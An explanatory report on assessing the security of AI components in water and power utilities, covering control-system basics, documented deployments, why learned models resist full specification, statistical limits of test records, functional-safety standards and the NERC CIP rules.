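# Security assessment of AI components in water and power control systems

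## How water and power control systems work and where AI enters them

Water and power utilities use computers to run their pumps, valves, breakers and generators, and some utilities now add machine-learning models to those computers. A security assessment of these models determines how an attacker could use them to cause harm and how much it is worth paying to prevent that. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The main kind of OT in a utility is the industrial control system, which consists of the controllers, operator screens, servers and links that run a physical process. An AI component is a part of such a system whose outputs come from a model learned from data. AI components include language models, which generate text in reply to text, and the agents that developers build on them.

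An assessment has three steps. The utility first chooses a security standard to follow. It then analyses its vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a component, configuration or procedure that an attacker could use to cause harm. Finally, it decides which countermeasures to pay for. These are technical, physical or organisational measures that lower the likelihood or consequence of an attack. Engineers devised all three steps for equipment with a specification, which states before use what a component must do for every input it may receive. Nobody can write a complete specification for a model learned from data, so a utility that installs such a model needs to re-examine each step.

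### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop of sensors, controllers and actuators around a physical process. At a water treatment plant, for example, an analyser measures the chlorine left in the water. A controller compares the reading with the target value, called the setpoint, and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump.

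The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a short program over and over. One common program is the proportional-integral-derivative rule. If e is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, the PLC computes the pump command u as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The controller's command depends on the current gap between the setpoint and the sensor reading, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the constants that weight these three terms when commissioning the plant, and anyone who knows them can calculate the command for any series of readings. Loops can also be nested, so that a slower loop supplies the setpoint of a faster one.

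Much of a utility's equipment is far from the plant. At an unstaffed reservoir or substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) does roughly the job of a PLC and sends data to the control center by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) connects the sites. Its control server polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), monitors for alarms and sends new setpoints. The local devices usually keep working between polls, so when a link breaks, operators tend to lose their view of the site before customers lose supply. Within a single large site, such as a treatment plant or power station, engineers often install a distributed control system instead, which divides the work among local controllers under central supervision.

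Operators monitor the process and change setpoints on screens called human-machine interfaces. A database called the data historian stores the process readings. It is often the most valuable system on site for AI projects because it holds the years of records needed to train a model.

A grid operator also has an energy-management system, which is control-room software that takes in SCADA measurements, estimates the state of the whole network, tests what would happen if a line or generator failed, and helps staff match generation to demand. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator manages about 1,250 generating units and 90% of the state's electric load. Faults in a grid this large can spread to other systems. In an example from NIST, a microwave link in a transmission SCADA system fails, operators lose control, a large generator drops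 out, a substation loses power, and the resulting blackout can reach water treatment plants that have no fault of their own.

A safety system has its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a reading crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, whatever the main controller is doing. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from control systems, though some newer products combine both in one device. The most formal type, the safety instrumented system, is typically found in refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites. A small waterworks more often relies on simple interlocks, such as a relay that stops the dosing pump when the water stops flowing.

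### Why a running process outranks a secret

Office computing puts the secrecy and accuracy of data first. In operational technology (OT), NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, and rejects any security measure that impairs safety. The priorities differ because OT controls physical processes. An office can restart its mail server at lunchtime, but a water plant that loses its dosing controller must either stop supplying water or supply water that it may not have disinfected properly. Similarly, locking a user out after three wrong passwords is sound practice in a bank, but in a control room it could prevent an operator from responding to a pressure surge.

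Confidentiality still matters in these systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, points out that network diagrams and asset inventories have lasting value to an attacker. It adds a problem specific to AI, which is that a model trained on pressure or flow readings may retain them in statistical form for years, although each reading normally matters only for a moment.

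The same priorities make patching slow. On an office network, a server can push a software update overnight. In a plant, both the vendor and the utility must test the update first, and the utility must plan any outage days or weeks ahead. Sometimes it must also revalidate the system afterwards. Many plants run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Others depend on one supplier, whose support contract may lapse if the utility installs another company's security software. NIST puts the typical life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Some older devices have no encryption, error logs or passwords.

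Machine-learning models are hard to maintain under this routine, in which a utility updates its PLCs as rarely as it can. The models lose accuracy when live conditions depart from those in the training data, a problem known as drift, so they must be updated and revalidated regularly.

### The Purdue model and its AI uses

Engineers commonly describe a control network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners attach examples of AI to each level:

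| Level | What sits there | AI uses listed in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as a chlorine analyser or a valve motor | A source of data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
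| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians and systems that manage operations across a site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems and company-wide analysis | Agents and language models for business workflows; analysis of OT and office data together to detect threats |

The agencies describe these as established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI could be used rather than where it has been deployed. Predictive models are mostly used at Levels 0 to 3, and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from the control network. The agencies also count ordinary PLC programs as a kind of AI because they automate decisions. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes them, since an engineer writes them line by line without using training data.

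A model that runs on a supervisory server and sends new setpoints to the PLCs is the hardest component to place in the table, though it is the most consequential use of AI in water treatment. It does more than issue the alerts and recommendations listed at Levels 2 and 3, but it is not a small model inside a controller at Level 1. The agencies advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

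### Sorting AI components by authority

Two components at the same level can differ greatly in how much they can affect the process, so an assessor also needs to rank them by authority. Read-only analysis has the least authority. The model receives copies of data and produces a score, a chart or an alarm, but has no path to the equipment. It can still do harm by missing a fault or by raising so many false alarms that operators start ignoring them.

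One step up, the model recommends a particular action, such as a dose, and an operator decides whether to enter it. This check protects the process only if the operator is able and willing to disagree. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills needed to notice a bad recommendation.

When a model writes setpoints, nobody has to approve each decision. The model sends a target to a conventional controller, which still drives the pump and applies any limits engineers have programmed into it. In closed-loop control, the model computes the pump or valve commands itself and receives the next sensor reading directly. The two arrangements can overlap. A model that rewrites a setpoint every five minutes from fresh readings closes an outer loop around the PLC's inner loop, and engineers may call that closed-loop control too. For security, it is useful to know whether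 a conventional controller with its own limits remains between the model and the pump.

Agents that call tools come last in the ordering, though they are not always the most powerful. The agencies define an AI agent as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. A tool is any other program the agent can invoke, such as a database query, an email account or a command to the SCADA server. An agent that can only query the historian has less authority than a component that writes setpoints. The same agent with an operator's SCADA account can issue any command the operator could, in a sequence no engineer specified. One edit to a configuration file can change an agent's place in the ordering without any change to the model.

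### What utilities run in 2025 and 2026

Most documented deployments sit at the low end of this ordering. South Korea is the main exception.

Researchers were already investigating neural networks for load forecasting in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024). Control rooms have been slower to adopt machine learning, and PJM (2024), a large US grid operator, concluded from its own experiments that AI would take time to reach its potential. ERCOT, another large US grid operator, uses two forecasting tools, one for the charge held in the system's batteries and one for large customers whose demand is flexible. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network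 supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

ERCOT also lists anomaly detection among its deployed uses, but in its fuller description the tool is still in development. The tool would replace a rule-based check of market data that could miss some errors for more than six months. ERCOT lists language models only among possible future uses, such as recommending emergency actions like load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid. It names the lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles as weaknesses of these models. This account covers only one operator, and local distribution companies may be further ahead or behind.

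In the water sector, read-only tools are the easiest to document. Suffolk County Water Authority in New York has signed a two-year, $135,000 contract for a model that ranks its 6,100 miles of mains by risk of breaking, according to WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026). The model uses past breaks, pipe age and material, soil chemistry, weather and land use to score how likely a main is to break, and a second score reflects how a break would affect the neighbourhood. One of the authority's engineers expects the software to pay for itself if it prevents seven to ten breaks a year. With repairs at $6,000 to $10,000 each and the contract at $67,500 a year, the range is closer to seven to twelve, still a small share of the authority's 500 or so annual breaks. Nobody has measured the actual saving yet. The tool also informs a replacement plan but does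 not control pumps, so an attacker who corrupted it could waste money but could not directly disrupt the supply.

Models that advise on treatment are also in service. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* (2026) reports that US plants are starting to use machine learning to inform operators, who still control the plant. *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, by staff at the engineering firm Jacobs, describes a cloud-based product at eight plants that goes somewhat further by producing automated dosing strategies. Its first model, which aimed to cut the power used for aeration in Tucson, Arizona, ran from April 2022 until it went offline in July 2024. Registe's *Utilizing Intelligent O&M to Harness Machine Learning* adds two case studies of disinfection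 dosing, at Agua Nueva and Wilmington. These accounts come from people with a stake in the product, so they are better evidence that the models ran than that the models achieved the savings their makers hoped for.

The clearest case of AI with high authority is the Hwaseong plant of K-water, South Korea's public water corporation. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the plant, reports that AI there runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. Notes from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government give the plant's capacity as 260,000 cubic metres a day and describe human involvement in setting the chemical injection rates as minimal. Slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (KGGTF, 2025) illustrate how such dosing works. The model uses residual chlorine, the current injection rate and temperature to predict how long water will stay in the sedimentation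 basin and how much chlorine will evaporate. It then uses these predictions to set the new injection rate. According to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a group of small and medium-sized companies led by BizData built the plant's AI systems, with different firms responsible for dosing and for pump scheduling. An assessor would therefore have to ask each firm about its own part.

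According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the corporation completed its pilot in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, but this plan doesn't establish how many plants adopted it. A 2023 World Economic Forum award citation, reproduced in Aquatech's *Korea K-water collaborates with OpenAI for water management plan*, credited the system with 19% less chemical use, 42% better labour efficiency and 10% less power use. An award citation is weak evidence for savings, and none of the figures concerns water quality or security.

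Elsewhere, automatic dosing is mostly at the pilot stage. Carollo, an engineering firm, is leading a 24-month study at a Los Angeles County wastewater plant in which models will adjust sodium hypochlorite and ammonia. The models will first run in shadow mode, computing doses while the existing controls still set them. They will then take over under an operator's supervision. The projected saving is $80,000 a year in chemicals. Natalie Beach, the principal investigator, told Water Online (2026) that conservative dosing, the practice the models must improve on, makes sense when compliance is at stake.

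An earlier proposal from Black & Veatch (2024) for another wastewater utility would keep more of the conventional design. A chemical equation would predict how chlorine decays, a learned model would correct only the equation's errors, and the existing feedback controller would stay in place. In December 2025 a Korean state institute announced that it had demonstrated autonomous treatment control (Asia Business Daily, *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*). AI in desalination is no further along. Najat Amin, a doctoral researcher quoted in Arab News' *How AI is reshaping the desalination industry in Saudi Arabia* (2026), says most projects are between laboratory models and site-specific pilots.

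Announced plans go well beyond the uses described above. The City of Busan intends to start building AI infrastructure for a reconstructed water plant in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029. In October 2025, K-water agreed with OpenAI to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). The start-up RLCore launched a product in 2026 that, according to the company's description in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, sits on top of existing controls, learns from a year or two of past data and keeps adapting as new readings arrive. If it works as described, the model will change somewhat in the months after a utility tests it.

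Language-model assistants are the least documented kind of AI component. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* (Gigi Karmous-Edwards and five co-authors, Water Online, 2026) describes a sector that gets promises of total transformation and warnings about autonomous agents, but little practical advice for utilities deciding what to do now.

### An invented utility as a worked example

The utility in this example and its numbers are invented. It supplies water to 60,000 people from one treatment plant and has a yearly revenue of $20 million, or about $333 per person. PLCs run the plant, RTUs run the outlying reservoirs and pumping stations, and a SCADA server and a historian support one control room. The utility adds three AI components.

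Component A is an anomaly detector. It receives copies of sensor readings and warns the operators when a pattern looks unusual, but it cannot write to any device. Component B is a model that writes chlorine-dose and pump setpoints. It runs at the supervisory level and sends the setpoints to the PLCs without an operator approving each one. A fallback is the conventional automatic or manual mode to which a process returns when an AI component fails or is distrusted. B's fallback is the set of fixed setpoints that the operators used before. If B saved as much as the Los Angeles County study projects, the gain would be 0.4% of revenue, which leaves little to spend on protection.

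Component C is a language-model assistant on the business network. It reads the historian and drafts work orders, and a maintenance supervisor decides which to issue. C is an agent that calls tools, but it has only two, and neither can control a pump. It can still affect the plant through people, because a technician who trusts a wrong work order may close the wrong valve.

In power systems, the counterpart is a load forecast that staff in a grid operator's control room use to decide how much generation to keep ready for the coming hours. The forecast is formally advisory, but an operator who has scheduled generation by it every day for a year may rarely overrule it. An error of a few percent on a hot afternoon can leave the grid short of reserves before anyone questions the forecast.

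## What it means that an AI component cannot be fully specified

An assessor examining the utility's three AI components, or the grid operator's load forecast, needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. With conventional equipment, the assessor consults the specification. A piece of pump logic small enough to check completely shows how this works.

### Checking a pump controller case by case

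Suppose a PLC fills a reservoir with one pump. One switch detects water at the pump's inlet, another closes when the tank is above its high mark, and a third closes when the tank is below its low mark. The PLC also remembers whether the pump was already running. The engineer writes the specification first. The pump must never run without water at its inlet, and never when the tank is above the high mark. Otherwise it must run when the tank is below the low mark, and between the marks it must stay as it was, on or off. The program is one line:

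run = inlet water AND NOT above high mark AND (below low mark OR already running)

Each of the four inputs is either yes or no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible cases.

| Inlet water | Above high mark | Below low mark | Already running | Pump | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | Off | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Either | Off | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Either | On | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | On | 1 |
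| Yes | No | No | No | Off | 1 |

Verification means checking a component against its specification. The engineer can check all sixteen cases in a few minutes, and the program passes every one.

The same program can fail validation, which checks that the component does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose the high-mark switch sticks closed. The tank drains until the low-mark switch closes too, so the PLC receives signals that the tank is both too full and too empty. The program keeps the pump off, as the specification requires, and the town runs out of water. Verification would not have found this problem, because the mistake is in the specification.

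Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently. ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The report warns that in machine learning, validation is a step within training that checks whether the model has settled, so that training can stop. A supplier who describes component B as validated may mean only that this check was done.

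In safety engineering, an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one (Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). A value can therefore be an error even if nobody specified the right one. For example, a load forecast is wrong if it is 10% below the demand that follows. B's doses are harder to judge, because nobody finds out afterwards what the ideal dose would have been.

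### Five problems behind one phrase

When people say that an AI component cannot be specified, they may mean any of five problems. The problems have different causes, and a utility that solves one may still have the other four.

Some requirements are too open-ended to specify fully. According to TR 5469, machine learning replaces the specification with a choice of training data and loss function (the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training). An assessor therefore cannot trace a behaviour back to an individual written requirement. The utility needs component A to flag unusual patterns because it cannot list them all. For component B, the utility can state a goal, such as keeping chlorine within legal limits at the lowest cost, but not the right dose for every condition of the river and the pipes. Nobody can define a good work order for every fault that component C might read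 about.

Some of this vagueness is avoidable. CISA and its partners describe a fictional generator project whose requirements include "Erroneous alarms are rare", which no one can test until someone replaces "rare" with a number. The same list caps data aggregation at 80% of network bandwidth, which a technician can measure. The utility could set a maximum number of false alarms a week for A, which would give it at least a partial specification.

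A clear requirement may still be impossible to check for every input. If B reads ten sensors that can each show 1,000 values, there are 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years. The proportional-integral-derivative rule in a PLC also has too many possible inputs to check one by one, but an engineer can reason from its formula. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so a few well-chosen tests can cover a lot. TR 5469 notes that most learned models lack this correspondence. It adds that training data meant to reduce one risk can disturb what the model has learned about another, so engineers can't verify each fix separately. This affects A and B, but it affects C most because C's input can be almost any text.

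Randomness is a problem for only some AI components. Many models are deterministic once trained, so the same readings always produce the same output. A and B would normally be of this kind, so if B computes a bad dose for some set of readings, it will do so every time those readings recur. According to CISA and its partners, engineers usually build randomness into language models so that the same request does not always get the same response. A single good answer from C is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to repeat each request many times and count the failures. Turning the randomness off would make C's answers more repeatable but not more correct. Randomness also does not prevent specification. A lottery machine is random, but it can be specified exactly by requiring that every ball be equally likely.

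Unlike these problems, drift can appear after a component has passed all its tests, because the model stays the same while its surroundings change. TR 5469 distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, perhaps because of a new season or a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right output changes. In the report's example, someone speeds up a machine, so workers must stand further away even though the distance sensor works as before.

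Data drift could affect A when the utility installs a new pump, whose normal vibration A might flag day after day. It could affect B when a flood brings muddier water than any in the training records. B could also be affected by concept drift if the utility relined its old mains, because the pipes might use up less chlorine and the same readings at the plant would then call for a lower dose. C could go wrong because an engineer renamed the data series in the historian. Software that monitors the inputs can detect many cases of data drift, but under concept drift the inputs may look normal, so someone has to compare the model's outputs with what happened.

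A supplier's update, by contrast, changes the model itself. C is the most exposed if it runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can replace the model without touching anything at the utility. A and B change when someone retrains them. An engineer can usually trace an edited line in a PLC program to the functions that use it, but retraining can alter every number in a model, so earlier test results may no longer hold. If a model never stops learning, like the RLCore product, this problem is permanent. CISA and its partners advise utilities to obtain explicit details of AI features by contract, along with the ability to disable them. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A utility would do well to add the right to advance notice of each new model and the right to keep the old one until it has rerun its tests.

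### The argument that nobody can assess an AI component

These problems suggest an argument that would end the assessment before it began:

1. To assess a component is to compare its behaviour with a specification.
2. An AI component has no complete specification.
3. Therefore nobody can assess an AI component.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The first premise is that assessment requires a specification, but the second is only that no complete specification exists. The argument needs the stronger premise that assessment requires a complete specification, which is much easier to dispute.

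The second premise is also too broad. When a model is simple enough, engineers can examine it after training and turn what it has learned into ordinary engineering knowledge, as TR 5469 allows. For example, a load forecast that adds up four weighted factors is a learned model, but an assessor can read the weights and work out how it will respond to any input. A model's stored numbers determine what it does, but they can't serve as its specification, because a specification states what the model must do and any model would pass a check against its own numbers.

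Assessment does not need a complete specification, because engineers can specify limits even where they cannot specify behaviour. Nobody knows the right dose for every condition, but the utility can define an operating envelope, the range of process values and commands that it accepts as safe whatever component issues them. It can then verify a simple program that blocks any dose outside that range, much as the engineer verified the pump logic. Some harm remains unassessed, because the envelope has to be wide enough for both summer and winter, and a dose inside it can still be wrong for today's water. TR 5469 warns that if engineers tighten simple limits too far, the model ends up imitating the limiter and the utility loses the benefit it paid for. Limits on outputs also do little for A, whose most dangerous output is silence during a real fault.

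Human operators are another counterexample. No utility has a document stating what an operator must do for every possible combination of alarms. Utilities examine operators on a sample of situations, give them written procedures, supervise new ones and restrict what each may do alone. If that counts as assessment, then assessment does not require a complete specification.

Human operators cannot be fully specified either, but an examiner knows a good deal about how people fail. A person who can handle twenty varied emergencies can probably handle a twenty-first that differs slightly, while a neural network may fail after a change too small for a person to notice. A confused operator will often hesitate or call a colleague, but classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, often fail silently, in the words of TR 5469, by giving wrong but confident answers. Two operators may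 also catch each other's mistakes, whereas two copies of the same model will make the same mistake. People are still an imperfect standard. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious self-driving car because he has not noticed the black ice. As with operators, an AI component can be assessed without a complete specification, but an examination that is adequate for a person may be too short for a model.

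The remaining objection is that a long enough record of good performance could replace a specification. We can calculate how long that record must be.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a component has an unknown probability p of failing in any one trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

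(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a component fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 4,700 trials for the same claim. For equipment that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without failure. Showing fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years.

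IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, provides a scale for these numbers by grading safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, has one table of targets for low-demand functions, which have to act no more than once a year, and another for functions in high-demand or continuous use. The table below lists the standard's established targets and the clean record needed to reach the least strict end of each level.

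| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

So 3,000 demands without a failure meet the failure target for SIL 3, while 34 years of running without a failure only just meet the target for SIL 1. Neither record would be enough to claim the level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the software. The levels apply to safety functions, and none of the utility's three components is one, but the targets still show how little a test record of ordinary length can prove about a component like B, which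 runs continuously.

Running many copies would shorten the wait. If all 43 plants in K-water's plan used the same model, together they would accumulate 34 years of operation in under ten months. But the plants treat different water, and if the model were tuned separately for each plant, each version would be a different component with only its own short record.

The independence that the formula requires is hard to achieve. If B wrote a setpoint every five minutes, it would make 3,000 decisions in eleven days, but most would be near-repeats because the water at 10:05 is almost the same as at 10:00. If those days were dry, the data would also include no floods. As TR 5469 points out, any confidence interval of this kind assumes that the test data are similar enough to the data in live use, an assumption that fails when the data drift. TR 5469 suggests including more rare, high-impact events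 in the test data than would occur naturally. This makes the test more rigorous, but the tester then has to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate for normal operation.

A statistical test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to judge whether each trial was a failure, but it does not need a right answer for every possible input. For B, the oracle might be a chlorine reading downstream, which would catch unsafe water but not a wasteful dose. For A, each demand is a genuine fault, and a utility serving 60,000 people will not have 3,000 of those on record, so most of the trials would have to be simulated.

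Statistical evidence can still be enough for a modest claim. If C drafted 300 varied work orders and a competent reviewer found no dangerous errors in them, the utility could be fairly confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100 orders. That rate may be acceptable if a supervisor reads every order before issuing it.

### Why an attacker breaks the assumption of random trials

The failure rate p is an average over the inputs that a component happens to receive. If D(x) is the probability of input x in normal operation, and f(x) is 1 when the component fails on x and 0 when it does not, then

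p = Σ D(x)·f(x)

A rare input adds almost nothing to this sum, however badly the component handles it. Suppose that B fails on one in a million inputs drawn from D. A test of 3,000 random inputs from D would miss the problem 99.7% of the time, and the tester would correctly report that B is reliable in normal operation. But an attacker does not draw inputs from D. An attacker who found a failing input and could feed it to B would cause a failure on the first attempt.

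Attackers have practical ways to find such inputs. TR 5469 describes adversarial attacks, which use optimisation to find tiny changes to an input that produce a very different output. Most demonstrations use images, but the report notes that the changes can be hidden equally well in numeric inputs, which would include sensor readings. Changes that fool one model often fool others of a different design, and by 2017 researchers had shown that physical attacks could work without access to a model's internal details. The threat to a particular plant depends on the equipment around the model, because an attacker who wants to mislead B must first be able to alter what its sensors measure or the data they send.

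A complete check protects against an attacker better than a low failure rate does. The engineer verified all sixteen cases of the pump logic, so an attacker has no untested input to look for. A fully verified limit on B's doses gives the same protection, because it holds whatever readings B receives. Neither check ensures that the inputs are true. An attacker who can fake the high-mark signal can still stop the pump, even though the program meets its specification.

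Integrity levels do not cover malicious action. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 contains binding requirements about malicious action only in the hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers to security standards such as IEC 62443. TR 5469 also excludes the control of malicious action from its scope. According to TR 5469, existing security standards are adequate for inputs that break the software itself, such as an overlong message that overflows a memory buffer, but insufficient for inputs that make an intact model compute the wrong answer. An assessor therefore has to search for damaging inputs as well as measure how often failures occur by chance.

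### The technology classes of TR 5469

Safety engineers have not rejected all AI for lacking a complete specification. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear function with hand-set parameters, under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are only partly sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods to cover the rest. For Class III, they cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component can contain technology from several classes. The code library that does a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

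The report combines the class with a usage level, whose letters are unrelated to the utility's components A, B and C. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system while it operates, and at Level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, sufficient separation ensures that the AI has no effect on the safety function. For Class III technology, the report identifies no adequate set of methods at any level except D, where existing standards are enough for every class. The report allows a model to continue learning in service only at Level D.

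At the invented utility, component B would probably be at Level C. It is not part of the interlock that stops the dosing pump, but its setpoints could change how often the interlock has to act (the demand rate), which the report gives as an example of indirect impact. At Level C, B could not keep learning in service, and its supplier would have to show that the model belongs in Class II. Component A could qualify for Level D if it only receives copies of data and the utility does not come to rely on its alarms for safety. Component C, the assistant, is harder to place because one of its work orders might concern the interlock. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

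TR 5469 is advisory, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. The first part will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC records show that the comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. The British standards body, BSI, says the series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

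IEC 61508 is also changing. The third edition clarifies how its scope relates to AI, and according to IEC (2026), its software part adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a change. Voting on both parts closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

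## How a utility chooses a security standard

Functional safety standards leave deliberate attacks to security standards. People use the word "standard" for four kinds of document. A binding rule is one that a regulator can punish a utility for breaking. A certifiable technical standard has requirements precise enough for an independent body to certify a product or company against them. A voluntary framework organises security work without prescribing much of it, and the utility judges its own progress. Sector guidance adapts the other three to one industry, such as water supply.

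IEC 62443, the main international standard for securing industrial control systems, is voluntary for most utilities, but a utility can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the purchase contract.

The choice has five steps:

1. List the legal duties, which depend on what the utility supplies, where, and to how many people.
2. Classify the assets by the harm that would follow if an attacker stopped or misused them.
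3. Set a target level of protection for each class of asset.
4. Choose controls, meaning the specific countermeasures that reach the target.
5. Collect evidence of conformity in a form that a regulator, insurer or customer will accept.

Utilities vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. The rules for large power companies set the classes, the levels and many of the controls, so most of a company's work is following the rules and proving that it has. US water utilities must by law assess their risks, but they get very little instruction about the rest.

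### The CIP standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can enforce them with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards cover the bulk electric system (BES), which is roughly the generators and lines connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The BES mostly excludes local distribution networks.

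A power company first identifies which of its devices are BES Cyber Assets. These are programmable devices whose loss or misuse would impair equipment that the grid relies on within 15 minutes of when the device was needed. Having a backup does not exempt a device. The controller of a large generator clearly meets the definition. A data historian usually does not, because the grid can run for 15 minutes without old readings, and a load forecast that staff use only for the next day may fall outside the definition for the same reason. Many of the same duties still apply to a historian if it shares a protected network with a device that meets the definition.

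The company then groups these devices into systems and rates each system by the facilities it serves. High-impact systems belong to the control centers that run large parts of the grid. Medium-impact systems include those at power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more and at 500-kilovolt substations. Everything else in the bulk electric system is low-impact, and this group includes most systems.

For high- and medium-impact systems, much of the work recurs on a fixed schedule. At least every 35 days, staff must check whether suppliers have released security patches for their equipment. They then have 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. The plan option matters in OT because a patch often has to wait for a planned outage.

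Staff must also keep a configuration baseline, which records each device's operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, open network ports and patches. Someone has to authorise every change to the baseline and check that it hasn't weakened the device's security. On high-impact systems, staff must also look for unauthorised changes every 35 days. The company must assess its vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and may do so on paper. High-impact systems also need an active test at least every 36 months, normally on a copy of the system.

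### What changed for power in 2026

The baseline rule suits a device that an auditor can inspect in person, but it fits poorly with virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several software-defined ones (virtual machines) that staff can copy, move or delete at will. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), also called Order 919, approves 11 revised CIP standards that accommodate virtualisation without requiring it. Companies may now manage changes by methods other than a fixed baseline. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the duties on staff training and access now extend to the people who administer the shared computers. A mistake by one of these administrators can affect every virtual machine on a shared computer at once.

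The most disputed part of Order 919 concerns equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Under the old process, the owner had to apply for an exception and propose another way to reduce the risk. The revised standards let the owner decide that a requirement exceeds the "system capability", document the limit and choose an alternative. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings, and companies told FERC that satellite clocks and door control panels have the same problem.

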